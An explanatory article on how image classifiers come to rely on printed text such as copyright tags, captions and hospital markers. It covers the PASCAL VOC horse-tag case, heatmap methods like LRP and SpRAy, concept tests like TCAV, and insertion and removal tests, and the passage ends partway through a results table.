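# Printed text as a shortcut in image classification

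## How a classifier comes to rely on printed text

An image classifier is a program that learns from examples to assign each image to one class from a fixed list (horse or dog, soap or cheese, healthy lung or pneumonia). If most of the example images of one class carry some writing, such as a copyright tag, a hospital's marker or the name on a packet, the program can learn to recognise the class by the writing. It then does well on images with the same writing but fails when the writing is missing or appears on an image of something else.

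### Training and held-out testing

TU Delft's *Course Notes GEO5017* describe building and testing a classifier in three steps. A developer gathers photographs and labels each one with its class. A learning procedure fits a classifier to the labelled photographs. The developer then has the classifier label photographs it has not processed before and compares its answers with the true labels.

Image classifiers are usually neural networks. The network takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the colour and brightness of each pixel. It multiplies and adds these numbers through a series of layers, using a very large set of adjustable weights, and produces a score for each class. The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. During training, a formula called the loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and an optimiser shifts each weight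 a little in the direction that reduces the loss. This repeats many times over the whole collection of labelled photographs.

The training loop gives the network no information about which pixels belong to the object. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a network that receives pictures of birds and their labels, but no information about what makes a waterbird a waterbird. The network can use any pattern of pixels that lowers the loss, including black print on a white packet.

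A network with enough weights could also lower the loss by memorising its training examples, so developers test it on photographs they kept out of training. *Datasets*, a page in Google's machine learning course, says that this is stronger proof of a model's fitness than testing on the training examples, and that developers traditionally get the test examples by splitting the original dataset. They shuffle the collection, train on most of it and test on the rest.

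Shuffling makes the training and test parts alike, even in their accidental patterns, so the test cannot reveal shortcuts. If 95% of the soap photographs in the collection show a printed word, so do about 95% of those in the test part, and a classifier that looks for the word will score well on both parts. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a held-out test as a kind of contract that covers average performance on future data from the same source as the training data. It does not cover photographs from other sources, which are often the ones people care about.

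### What a shortcut is

The general idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real use. In a toy demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with this layout, but its performance dropped to random guessing on images without it, because it had learned the positions of the shapes instead of the shapes themselves.

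At least three rules would have classified the original images correctly: using shape, using position, or counting white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three also work on test images with the same layout, so an investigator can't use such images to find out which rule the network has learned. The test images have to differ systematically from the training images. The position rule fails if positions are random, and pixel counting fails if sizes are random.

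Printed words can play the part that position plays here, with the added difficulty that real photographs offer many cues at once.

### An invented example: soap and cheese

In an invented example, a training set contains 1,000 photographs of soap and 1,000 of cheese. A printed word is visible in 95% of the soap photographs and 5% of the cheese photographs. A rule that answers "soap" when a word is visible and "cheese" otherwise would be correct on 95% of each class in a held-out test with the same proportions. If the soap were then photographed unwrapped, with no words visible, the rule would answer "cheese" every time and its accuracy on soap would fall to 0%.

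One might hope that other cues would rescue a real classifier. Suppose there is also a shape cue that is right 80% of the time: 80% of the soap looks soap-shaped, and so does 20% of the cheese. Assume that the two classes are equally common and that, within each class, the word and the shape are independent of one another. Then Bayes' rule combines the cues by multiplication. Start from even odds, and multiply by how much likelier each observation is for soap than for cheese. For an unwrapped bar of soap with the right shape:

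odds of soap = (0.80 / 0.20) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 4 × 1/19 = 4/19

Odds of 4 to 19 are a probability of 4/23, or about 0.17. The missing word alone would have given 0.05, so the correct shape raised the probability, but not enough to outweigh the missing word, and the answer is still "cheese".

Likewise, a cheese-shaped item with a word on it has odds of 19 to 4 in favour of soap. The classifier that uses both cues therefore always gives the same answer as the word rule, and the shape changes only its confidence.

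| Rule | Held-out test | Unwrapped soap | Unwrapped cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| Shape only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Word and shape combined | 95% | 0% | 100% |

A developer normally has only the first column to go by, and the shape rule ranks last there. The shape cue could outweigh the absence of a word only if it were right more than 95% of the time.

On data like its training data, no classifier using these two cues can do better than the combined classifier. D'Amour and colleagues call it a structural failure when the best rule for the training data has to use a misleading feature. They distinguish this from a second problem, which arises in the example if the shape cue is also right 95% of the time. The word rule and the shape rule then tie on the held-out test, so a developer cannot use the score to choose between them. D'Amour and colleagues found that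 training runs identical except for the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights, can produce classifiers that rely on different shortcuts.

Real networks may also rely on an easy cue more than Bayes' rule would justify. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They built artificial datasets with two cues and compared trained networks with the statistically best classifier, which also makes some use of the shortcut. In one experiment the proper cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier would have, and the excess was greater in deeper networks. In another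 experiment, which used simple drawings, a standard network relied too much on the colour of a large circle, although the colour of a smaller square predicted the label better.

None of these experiments involved lettering. Big bold letters on a packet look like a highly available cue and a faint watermark looks like a weaker one, but that is a guess that needs checking for each classifier.

### Spurious correlations, and text that is proper evidence

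*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes shortcuts from spurious correlations, which is more useful than treating the terms as interchangeable, as many authors do. A spurious correlation is an association in a dataset between a class and a feature that is not part of what makes something a member of that class. A shortcut is a classifier's reliance on such a feature to make decisions. The same data can produce one classifier that takes the shortcut and another that does not. The feature at issue here is a text artefact, which is writing in a training image that correlates with the class label but is not part of the object.

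Formal definitions of a shortcut feature exist, but *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still haven't agreed on a single one. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with classifiers of written text, counts an attribute *a* as spuriously correlated with a label *y* when P(*y* | *a*) differs from P(*y*). In the invented data, 50% of all photographs show soap, compared with 95% of those with a word and 80% of those with the shape, so both the word and the shape meet this definition. Because it includes every informative feature, proper or accidental, someone still has to decide which features are proper.

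*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which studies software that chooses which algorithm to run on a problem, divides the input from the start into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks during training, but carries none in deployment. The soap and cheese example fits this well. Among soap-shaped items in the training data, the probability of soap is about 0.99 with a word and 0.17 without one, so the word adds a great deal of information beyond the shape. Among unwrapped goods, no item has a word, so the absence of a word adds no information.

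The task determines which features belong in the core part. A classifier that tells two brands of soap apart should use the name on the wrapper, since the bars themselves may look nearly identical. But if the task is to recognise soap, it should not rely on the name, because a bar is still soap without its wrapper. The 2024 survey reverses its bird example to make the same point: if someone wanted to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird a spurious one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations about it.

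A harder, intermediate case is a shop that might want a classifier only for wrapped goods on its own shelves. The word rule would work there as long as the packaging stayed the same and products stayed on their own counters. Whether to call the rule a shortcut depends on how far beyond those shelves the classifier is expected to work. Developers ought to settle this before testing, since a drop in accuracy on unwrapped goods is a fault only if the classifier was meant to handle them.

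*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), a study of marks on chest X-rays, points out that the link between a shortcut feature and the label may break or even reverse in use. A reversal is worse than a break. If a word appeared on 5% of the soap and 95% of the cheese, a rule that labels images with the word as soap and the rest as cheese would score 5%, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

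### Overlaid text and scene text

Text in a photograph is either overlaid text or scene text. Overlaid text, such as a caption, web address or watermark, is added to the image file after the picture is taken. Scene text was physically in front of the camera, on a package, a sticker or a street sign. Smirnov and Tewari (2022) make this distinction in *Rooms with Text* for photographs of furnished rooms from a large online retailer. They describe a watermark as a semi-transparent logo or inscription added in editing, for example to protect intellectual property.

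People can usually tell overlaid text from scene text. Smirnov and Tewari had five workers label each of 4,836 pictures as containing overlaid text, scene text, both or neither. All five agreed on 60.2% of the pictures, and three or four agreed on another 34.2%. The workers often missed scene text that was tiny, partly hidden or near the edge, until the researchers drew boxes around the places likely to contain it. Someone checking a training set by eye for stray text will probably miss some too.

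The two kinds of text tend to have different origins. Overlaid text usually reflects where the pictures came from. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) altered images to push a classifier towards the answer "granny smith", the apple, and text-like marks appeared in the results. The paper hypothesises that many of the training pictures for that class carried a watermark, in particular one from the agency iStockphoto. Watermarks have no connection to apples themselves, so a different choice of sources would have avoided the link. The 2024 survey calls such correlations sampling-induced. It calls correlations that also hold outside the dataset world-induced, and most package labels belong to this second group. Soap is sold in printed wrappers, so even a larger and more careful collection of shop photographs would reproduce the association.

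A developer can crop or erase a watermark without altering the object in the image. Lettering on a wrapper is part of the object's appearance, as are the wrapper's colours and shape, so the cleanest way to remove it is to take another photograph.

### Presence and content

A classifier can depend on the presence of writing, so that any characters will do, or on its content, so that the specific word matters. The soap rule above depends only on presence, so the classifier would label an image "soap" even if the large letters in it spelled "CHEDDAR".

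In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) directly measured how much classifiers rely on the mere presence of text. They tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They stamped random seven-character strings onto 998 ImageNet photographs and checked how well the score for each class separated the stamped copies from the clean ones. Because the strings were meaningless, a class whose score reliably changed was responding to the look of writing. For Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits, the most responsive classes were ones like "web site" and "book jacket", where writing is natural evidence and the response does no obvious harm. Chinese characters had a stronger effect, and it appeared in classes with no such connection to text. A classifier can therefore respond to arbitrary characters from one script without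 responding the same way to those from another.

A model can rely on what printed text says only if it can in some sense read. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images from the web with their captions and published in 2021. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) tested whether the part of CLIP that processes images would match a picture of a written word, such as "playground", with a photograph of the thing. CLIP did so far more often than chance. Detecting lettering alone could not produce this result, because every picture of a word contains lettering.

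CLIP can also match letter strings that have no meaning. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used a version of the Stroop test, in which colour names appear in ink of various colours. CLIP chose the correct description for 88 of 90 images when the descriptions had the form "The text says X", and for 18 of 90 when they had the form "Written in X color". When the researchers printed the made-up word "zarp", CLIP treated it as a colour too. Such a model can therefore read text without understanding it, and relying on the text's content means only that the particular characters affect the model's output.

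A third possibility is that a network trained on thousands of images containing the same logo in the same typeface has learned the logo as a picture. Random letters, or the same name in another font, would then have little effect on its classifications.

### Heatmaps, removal tests and insertion tests

Investigators often first suspect that a classifier relies on printed text when they look at a heatmap, also called a feature attribution, which shows a score for how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. If the high scores in a photo of a horse fall on a caption in the corner and not on the horse, they have a reason to test whether the caption affects the prediction.

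Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on printed text by changing the text and measuring how the classifier's answers change. A removal test measures how accuracy changes when someone erases the text or shows the object without it. An insertion test measures how often predictions move to a class when someone adds text associated with that class to images of other things. Both are what D'Amour and colleagues call contrastive evaluations, which compare a model's outputs on matched versions of the same input. If the edit alters nothing else in the image, a changed answer points to the text.

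In a removal test on the held-out photographs, the invented word rule's accuracy falls from 95% to 0% on soap and rises from 95% to 100% on cheese. Overall accuracy falls only to 50%, so anyone who reported that figure alone would miss that the rule now gets every soap photograph wrong. An insertion test adds a word to the 95% of cheese photographs that had none, and the rule then labels all of them "soap". Neither test would change the shape rule's answers.

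An insertion test can also show whether a classifier responds to the presence of text or to what the text says. The investigator runs the test twice, once with the word that goes with the class and once with random characters of the same size, colour and position. Similar numbers of changed answers suggest that the classifier is responding to the presence of text. If only the real word has an effect, a third run with that word in a different typeface helps to show whether the model recognises the word itself or only a logo.

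## Horse photographs with a copyright tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse photographs have a copyright tag at the bottom, often in the left corner. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on the collection and found that one relied heavily on this tag to recognise horses.

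Much the same team later ran further tests. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares the classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's reactions.

### Where the tag came from

The tagged photographs came from a single online archive of horse pictures. The tag is overlaid text that covers only a small number of pixels. It appears on about a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training and test sets, so a classifier that used it would be more accurate on the test set.

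The tag went unnoticed for almost a decade. Lapuschkin and colleagues say a very attentive person could have spotted it, but they suppose that anyone checking the photographs was looking at the objects they expected to find. Also, few people would look through all 9,963 photographs.

### Two classifiers with nearly equal scores for horses

The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. It converts a photograph to greyscale and describes the edges in each of many small, overlapping patches with a list of numbers. It then compares these lists with 256 typical patch patterns learned from the training photographs and summarises how the patches differ from them. It makes one such summary for the whole photograph, three for strips of it and four for its quarters. Finally, it multiplies each number in the summaries by a learned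 weight and adds up the results to give a score.

The collection has 20 classes, and one photograph can show several of them, such as a horse and a person. The Fisher vector classifier therefore has 20 separate detectors, one for each class. A positive score from the horse detector means "horse", and a negative one means "no horse".

The other classifier was a deep neural network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers trained it further on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a later edition of the collection.

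They compared the two by average precision on the 2007 test photographs. To calculate it for horses, one ranks all the test photographs by horse score and works down the list, checking what share of the photographs so far show a horse. The result is 100% if every photograph with a horse ranks above every photograph without one.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
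| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The network was about 12 points better on average but only about one point better on horses. Someone choosing a horse detector from these scores alone would have had little reason to prefer it.

The tag cannot account for all of the Fisher vector classifier's score on horses. A detector that used only the tag would find about one horse in five, far too few for an average precision of 80%. The classifier must have had other ways to recognise the untagged horses.

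### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The researchers found the tag by making heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced. LRP takes the score a classifier gives to one class for one photograph and divides it among the pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance, which counts as evidence for the class if it is positive and against the class if it is negative.

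Each layer of a neural network consists of units that do the multiplying and adding, and LRP works backwards through these layers. Each unit passes its relevance down to its inputs in the layer below, in proportion to how much each input contributed to its sum. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to unit j (the input's value times the weight), then the relevance of input i is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

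The fraction is input i's share of everything that went into unit j. An input usually feeds several units, so the outer sum adds up the relevance it receives from each. The shares for each unit add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score.

In an invented example, a horse score depends on two units, one that responds to the tag and one that responds to a horse's outline. The tag unit has a value of 2 and a weight of 3, so it contributes 6. The outline unit has a value of 1 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 2. The score of 8 is divided in proportion to these contributions, which gives the tag unit a relevance of 6/8 × 8 = 6 and the outline unit a relevance of 2/8 × 8 = 2. If two pixels contributed 1.5 and 0.5 to the tag unit's value of 2, they get three quarters and one quarter of its relevance,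 or 4.5 and 1.5. The total is still 4.5 + 1.5 + 2 = 8.

The basic formula can produce extreme relevances when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 4 and its two inputs contributed 10 and −9.9. Their sum is 0.1, so the formula gives them relevances of 400 and −396. These correctly add up to 4, but they would make everything else in the heatmap hard to see. One remedy is to move the sum in the denominator away from zero by a fixed amount, ε. With ε = 1, the relevances shrink to about 36.4 and −36, but they add up to only about 0.4, so most of the original 4 is lost.

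Bach, Montavon and colleagues accepted this loss when they extended LRP to Fisher vector classifiers, because the version with ε gave the best heatmaps in their tests. For the network, they used a variant that handles positive and negative contributions separately.

Keeping the total constant does not guarantee a sensible heatmap either. Bach, Binder and colleagues point out that many ways of dividing a score satisfy this condition, and that some are misleading. If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a score of 4, the basic formula gives them relevances of 6 and −2. Dividing the score in proportion to the size of the contributions, ignoring their signs, would give 3 and 1. The total is still 4, but the second input now appears to support the class when it lowered the score.

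Heatmaps therefore need to be checked too. Bach, Montavon and colleagues scrambled regions of photographs one at a time, starting with the region LRP rated most relevant, and recorded how the Fisher vector classifier's score fell. The score fell faster than when they scrambled the regions in random order, so the heatmaps did contain information about what affected it.

### What the heatmaps showed

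On a tagged horse photograph, nearly all the relevance for the Fisher vector classifier was in the bottom-left corner, where the tag was. For the network, it was on the horse and rider. The researchers also averaged the heatmaps of a random sample of horse photographs. The bottom-left corner stood out again for the Fisher vector classifier, while the network's relevance was concentrated around the middle.

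The two sets of heatmaps are not perfectly comparable. For the Fisher vector classifier, LRP can assign relevance only to whole patches and then spreads it evenly over the pixels in each patch, so its heatmaps are blurrier. But the blur can't explain why the relevance was in a corner instead of on the horse.

### Removing the tag and adding it to a car

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited photographs to test whether the tag really affected the answer. They erased it from a horse photograph (a removal test) and pasted it onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow (an insertion test). The horse detector of the Fisher vector classifier gave these answers:

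| Picture | Without the tag | With the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | No horse | Horse |
| Sports car on a meadow | No horse | Horse |

In all four cases, the network's answer depended on the tag and not the animal. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the relevance in the corner of the heatmap disappeared, but the rest of the heatmap and the network's score barely changed.

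These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap because they show what the classifier does when the tag is absent. A heatmap only divides up the score for the photograph as it is. In the invented example above, the tag unit received 6 of the 8 points of relevance, so the heatmap would be brightest on the tag. But without the tag, the score would still be positive, at 2, so the classifier would still answer "horse". Heatmaps can be more misleading than this. In experiments published in 2026, they lit up on watermarks that the model did not use.

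The heatmap also shows only where the relevant pixels are, and the bottom-left corner of a photograph contains grass or sand as well as a tag. The tagged photographs may resemble one another in other ways too, since they came from the same archive. Comparing two copies of one photograph that differ only in the tag rules out these explanations.

The edits were tested on individual pictures with a yes-or-no result, so they establish that the tag can decide the answer but not how often it does. The car was also standing in a meadow, a likely place for a horse, and the tag might have had less effect on a car in a city street. Because the researchers pasted in the actual tag, the test does not show whether other lettering in the same corner would have worked as well. The classifier cannot read, so it may have learned the tag as a pattern of edges.

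Lapuschkin and colleagues split all the horse photographs in the test set into those with the tag and those without, and measured each classifier's recall, the share of horses it found. The Fisher vector classifier had considerably higher recall on the tagged photographs, while the network's recall was about the same on both. If the tagged horses were easier to recognise, the network should have done better on them too.

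Such comparisons can be misleading, however. Both classifiers also seemed to do better on photographs with the wooden hurdles used in showjumping, which suggests that both were using the hurdles. But the network's heatmaps put the relevance on the horses, which were facing the camera in mid-jump, and on the riders' knees. The hurdles happened to appear with a pose that the network recognised well. Erasing the hurdles would test this explanation more directly.

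### Why the network did not use the tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between the two classifiers. The Fisher vector classifier summarises each quarter of the photograph separately. The tag is usually at the bottom left, so it usually affects the same group of numbers, and the final step can give those numbers large weights. The 2007 training set was also fairly small and not very varied. The network had already learned from the much larger ImageNet collection, which includes classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), so it could recognise horse-like animals before it was trained on PASCAL VOC.

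Image size may have mattered too. The network worked on squares of 227 by 227 pixels, while the Fisher vector classifier worked on photographs up to 480 pixels long, in which small lettering is easier to detect.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two classifiers differed in design, image size and training photographs. The deep network turned out to have a shortcut of its own, which the researchers had missed when they inspected its heatmaps by eye, so the experiment doesn't show that deep networks are immune to shortcuts.

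### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Looking at heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person may miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a class into groups so that a person can inspect a few from each.

SpRAy first computes an LRP heatmap for every photograph of the class and shrinks each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 squares. This gives the heatmaps the same shape and makes them quicker to compare. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave similar results.

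Next, SpRAy links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, forming a network. If the classifier recognises some photographs by a tag and others by a rider, the heatmaps in each group will mostly be linked to others in the same group.

To count the groups, SpRAy records the links in a matrix W, in which an entry is 1 if two heatmaps are linked and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, D, has each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal. SpRAy then calculates the eigenvalues of L = D − W. (The researchers rescaled L so that they could compare classes with different numbers of photographs.) The number of eigenvalues that are exactly zero equals the number of completely separate groups.

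For example, suppose six heatmaps form two groups of three, with links between all the heatmaps in a group but none between the groups. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The two zeros mean there are two groups. If we add one link between the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. There is now only one zero, but the second eigenvalue is still small and a large jump follows it. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so SpRAy looks for this jump, called the eigengap.

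A standard clustering method then assigns each heatmap to a group. A person still has to look at each group and work out what its heatmaps have in common.

For the horse photographs and the Fisher vector classifier, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. The researchers identified four ways in which the classifier recognised horses:

- a horse and rider
- the tag on an upright photograph
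- hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition
- the tag on a wide photograph

The tag probably forms two groups because shrinking upright and wide photographs to the same square grid moves and stretches the tag differently. The riders and hurdles help explain how the classifier found horses in photographs without a tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues predict that the classifier would probably fail to detect horses in real use. This may be too pessimistic for photographs of riding competitions, though a horse alone in a field would be harder to detect.

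The researchers also applied the same clustering to the photographs themselves and to the network's heatmaps. In both cases, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. Sorting the photographs by appearance would therefore not have singled out the tagged ones.

The researchers already knew about the tag when they ran SpRAy, so finding it again served as a check on the method. The result was encouraging. When they ranked all 20 classes by how clearly the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps split into groups, horses came first.

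### Boats and aeroplanes

Boats came second in that ranking. The Fisher vector classifier recognised them mainly by the water below them, and the boats themselves often counted as evidence against the class because they hid some of the water. The classifier labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". For the network, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat.

SpRAy's new finding was that the network relied on the image borders for some aeroplane photographs. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the empty space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. Aeroplane photographs often have blue sky at the top and bottom, so the added strips were plain blue. SpRAy found a group of heatmaps with high relevance along these borders, which nobody had noticed when inspecting the heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand.

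The researchers tested this by filling the borders in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score on aeroplane photographs, random noise the most and plain sky blue the least. On photographs without aeroplanes, borders of a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score. Most of the network's relevance was on the aeroplanes, so it did not depend mainly on the borders, but the researchers warn that it might give many false alarms if someone pointed a camera at an empty sky.

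SpRAy can find the tag and the blue borders easily because they appear in nearly the same place in many photographs. It compares heatmaps square by square, so it would probably have more trouble with lettering whose position varies, such as the name on a packet photographed from different angles. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the method to ImageNet, a far larger and more varied set of photographs.

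## Experiments that plant text in the training images

The horse photographs already had the tag, so the researchers had to work out afterwards how much the classifier relied on it. In other experiments, researchers have added text to the training images. They can train one model on images in which the text is correlated with a class and another on images in which it is not, then add or remove the text to confirm that the models differ. They can also use these models to check explanation methods, such as heatmaps, which are meant to show what a trained model's predictions depend on.

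### Captions on zebras, cabs and cucumbers

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. With probability p, they replaced the correct word with a random one, such as "rabbit". At p = 0, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At p = 0.3, about 30% of the pictures had a random word. At p = 1, every picture had a random word, so the captions were useless for identifying the class.

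The researchers trained four networks, each with a different p, and tested them on pictures without captions. Low accuracy on a class meant that the network had relied on the caption to recognize it.

For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every p, even when the caption was always correct. For cucumbers, the result varied. Accuracy on images without captions rose with p, so the networks relied more on the captions when the captions were more reliable.

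A word that predicts a class perfectly therefore doesn't guarantee a shortcut. At p = 0, both the picture and the caption identify a cab, so which one the network relies on may depend on how easily it can extract each, as in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues. Perhaps cabs are easier to recognise than cucumbers, but that is a guess.

Kim and colleagues call the removal test an approximation of the truth. High accuracy without captions shows that the picture is enough when there is no caption, but not that a wrong caption would have no effect. A network that reliably recognised plain cabs might still have misclassified a cab labelled "cucumber".

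### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues used the captions to check their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). TCAV estimates whether a concept that a person chooses, such as "caption" or "stripes", raises a network's score for a class.

The person collects example images of the concept and a set of random images. As few as 30 examples were enough in some of the paper's tests. The person then runs all the images through the network and records the activations, which are the outputs of the units, in one layer. A simple classifier learns a flat boundary that separates the activations of the concept images from those of the random ones. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the concept images.

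Next, the method calculates how the score for a class would change if the activations for an image moved slightly in that direction. If g is the gradient, which lists how fast the class score rises with each activation, then the sensitivity of image x to the concept is:

S(x) = g(x) · *v*

Suppose the layer has two units and *v* = (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient for one picture of a cucumber is (2, −1), its sensitivity is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0, so moving towards "caption" raises the cucumber score. For a picture with gradient (0.5, −1), the sensitivity is −0.2, and the same move lowers the score.

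The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. If 90 of 100 cucumber pictures have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.9. A score near 1 means the concept nearly always pushes the network towards the class, and a score near 0.5 means it pushes towards the class about as often as away from it.

Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if the concept is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They kept a concept only if its scores differed from 0.5 consistently enough to pass a statistical test.

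For the captioned pictures, they made "image" vectors from the pictures of each class and "caption" vectors from pictures in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of the removal test. For cabs, the score for the image concept was high at every value of p. For cucumbers, it rose with p, as did accuracy on caption-free pictures.

### Asking people to read the heatmaps

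Kim and colleagues also showed 50 online workers heatmaps from the networks with p = 0 and p = 1. Each worker saw results from one network and did six tasks, covering the three classes and two kinds of heatmap. In each task, the worker looked at four pictures with their heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

From the heatmaps, workers identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 50 workers doing six tasks each, that difference could easily be luck. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For the cabs at p = 0, they judged the caption more important, although the network relied more on the picture.

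This is a poor result for heatmaps, but the comparison with TCAV wasn't quite fair. The researchers compared the TCAV scores directly with the removal test, without anyone having to interpret the scores, whereas they evaluated the heatmaps by how untrained people interpreted them.

### Weaknesses of concept tests

Later work has found several ways concept tests can mislead. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. In one dataset, only triangles could be red. A network trained on it recognised every striped triangle in the test set, so it was probably not using colour, but "red" still had a high TCAV score for the striped triangle class. Because every red shape in the training data was a triangle, the vector for "red" also pointed partly towards "triangle".

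Text that appears on only one class could cause the same problem. If a watermark appears only on dogs, the vector for "watermark" may point partly towards "dog", and the score for dogs could be high even if the network ignores the watermark. Kim and colleagues reduced this risk by shuffling the background pixels in their caption examples. But all of those examples then had scrambled backgrounds, so the vector might also have partly represented the scrambling.

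The result can also depend on which layer is tested. In one network, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score for a class in one layer and lower it in the next. For 14% of the concepts and classes that Nicolson and colleagues tested in a network trained on ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers gave a different result from the rest. A vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the examples. One made from images with stripes on the left represented stripes on the left, not stripes in general. Someone who tests for a tag in the bottom-left corner could therefore miss the effect of the same tag at the top right. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, checking which concepts have similar vectors, and mapping which parts of the image a vector depends on.

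*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with the TCAV score, which counts only whether each sensitivity is positive, so 0.01 counts as much as 3. If a concept has almost no effect, tiny differences between sets of examples can flip many of the signs, and collecting more examples may not prevent this. The paper proposes replacing each yes-or-no count with a smooth value between 0 and 1. At one setting, a sensitivity of 0.01 would count as about 0.50 and a sensitivity of 3 as nearly 1.

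Because TCAV ignores the size of an effect, a score of 1 for a caption means that the caption direction raises the class score for every image, but possibly by too little to change any prediction. An insertion test would show whether adding the caption changes predictions.

### A hospital tag on hand radiographs

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who, unlike Kim and colleagues, did not know which cue to look for. Their example is an engineer who receives a finished model and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag.

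One of their datasets consisted of hand radiographs, which a model had to sort into five stages of bone development, from infancy to after puberty. The researchers added an "MGH" tag to the images in the pre-puberty class. They also ran experiments with knee radiographs and photographs of dogs, and with two other artefacts, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

To confirm that a model relied on an artefact, they calculated its spurious score. For an artefact c that goes with class j, this is:

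SC = P( model answers j for x with c added | model does not answer j for x )

Here x is an image without the artefact. Suppose a model assigns 400 untagged radiographs to classes other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag changes 360 of these predictions to pre-puberty, the spurious score is 360/400 = 0.90. The score is thus the result of an insertion test that includes only images the model did not already assign to the class.

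Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class. These cut-offs give a clear contrast, but they leave out models that rely on text only some of the time.

### Known tags, unknown tags and false alarms

The researchers tested four kinds of heatmap. The gradient method scores each pixel by how much a small change in it would alter the prediction. SmoothGrad averages such heatmaps over noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from black. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network.

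They compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they took 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ideal heatmap for a spurious model marked the tag and nothing else. The results for hand radiographs were:

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
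| Known tag: spurious model on tagged images, and the ideal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
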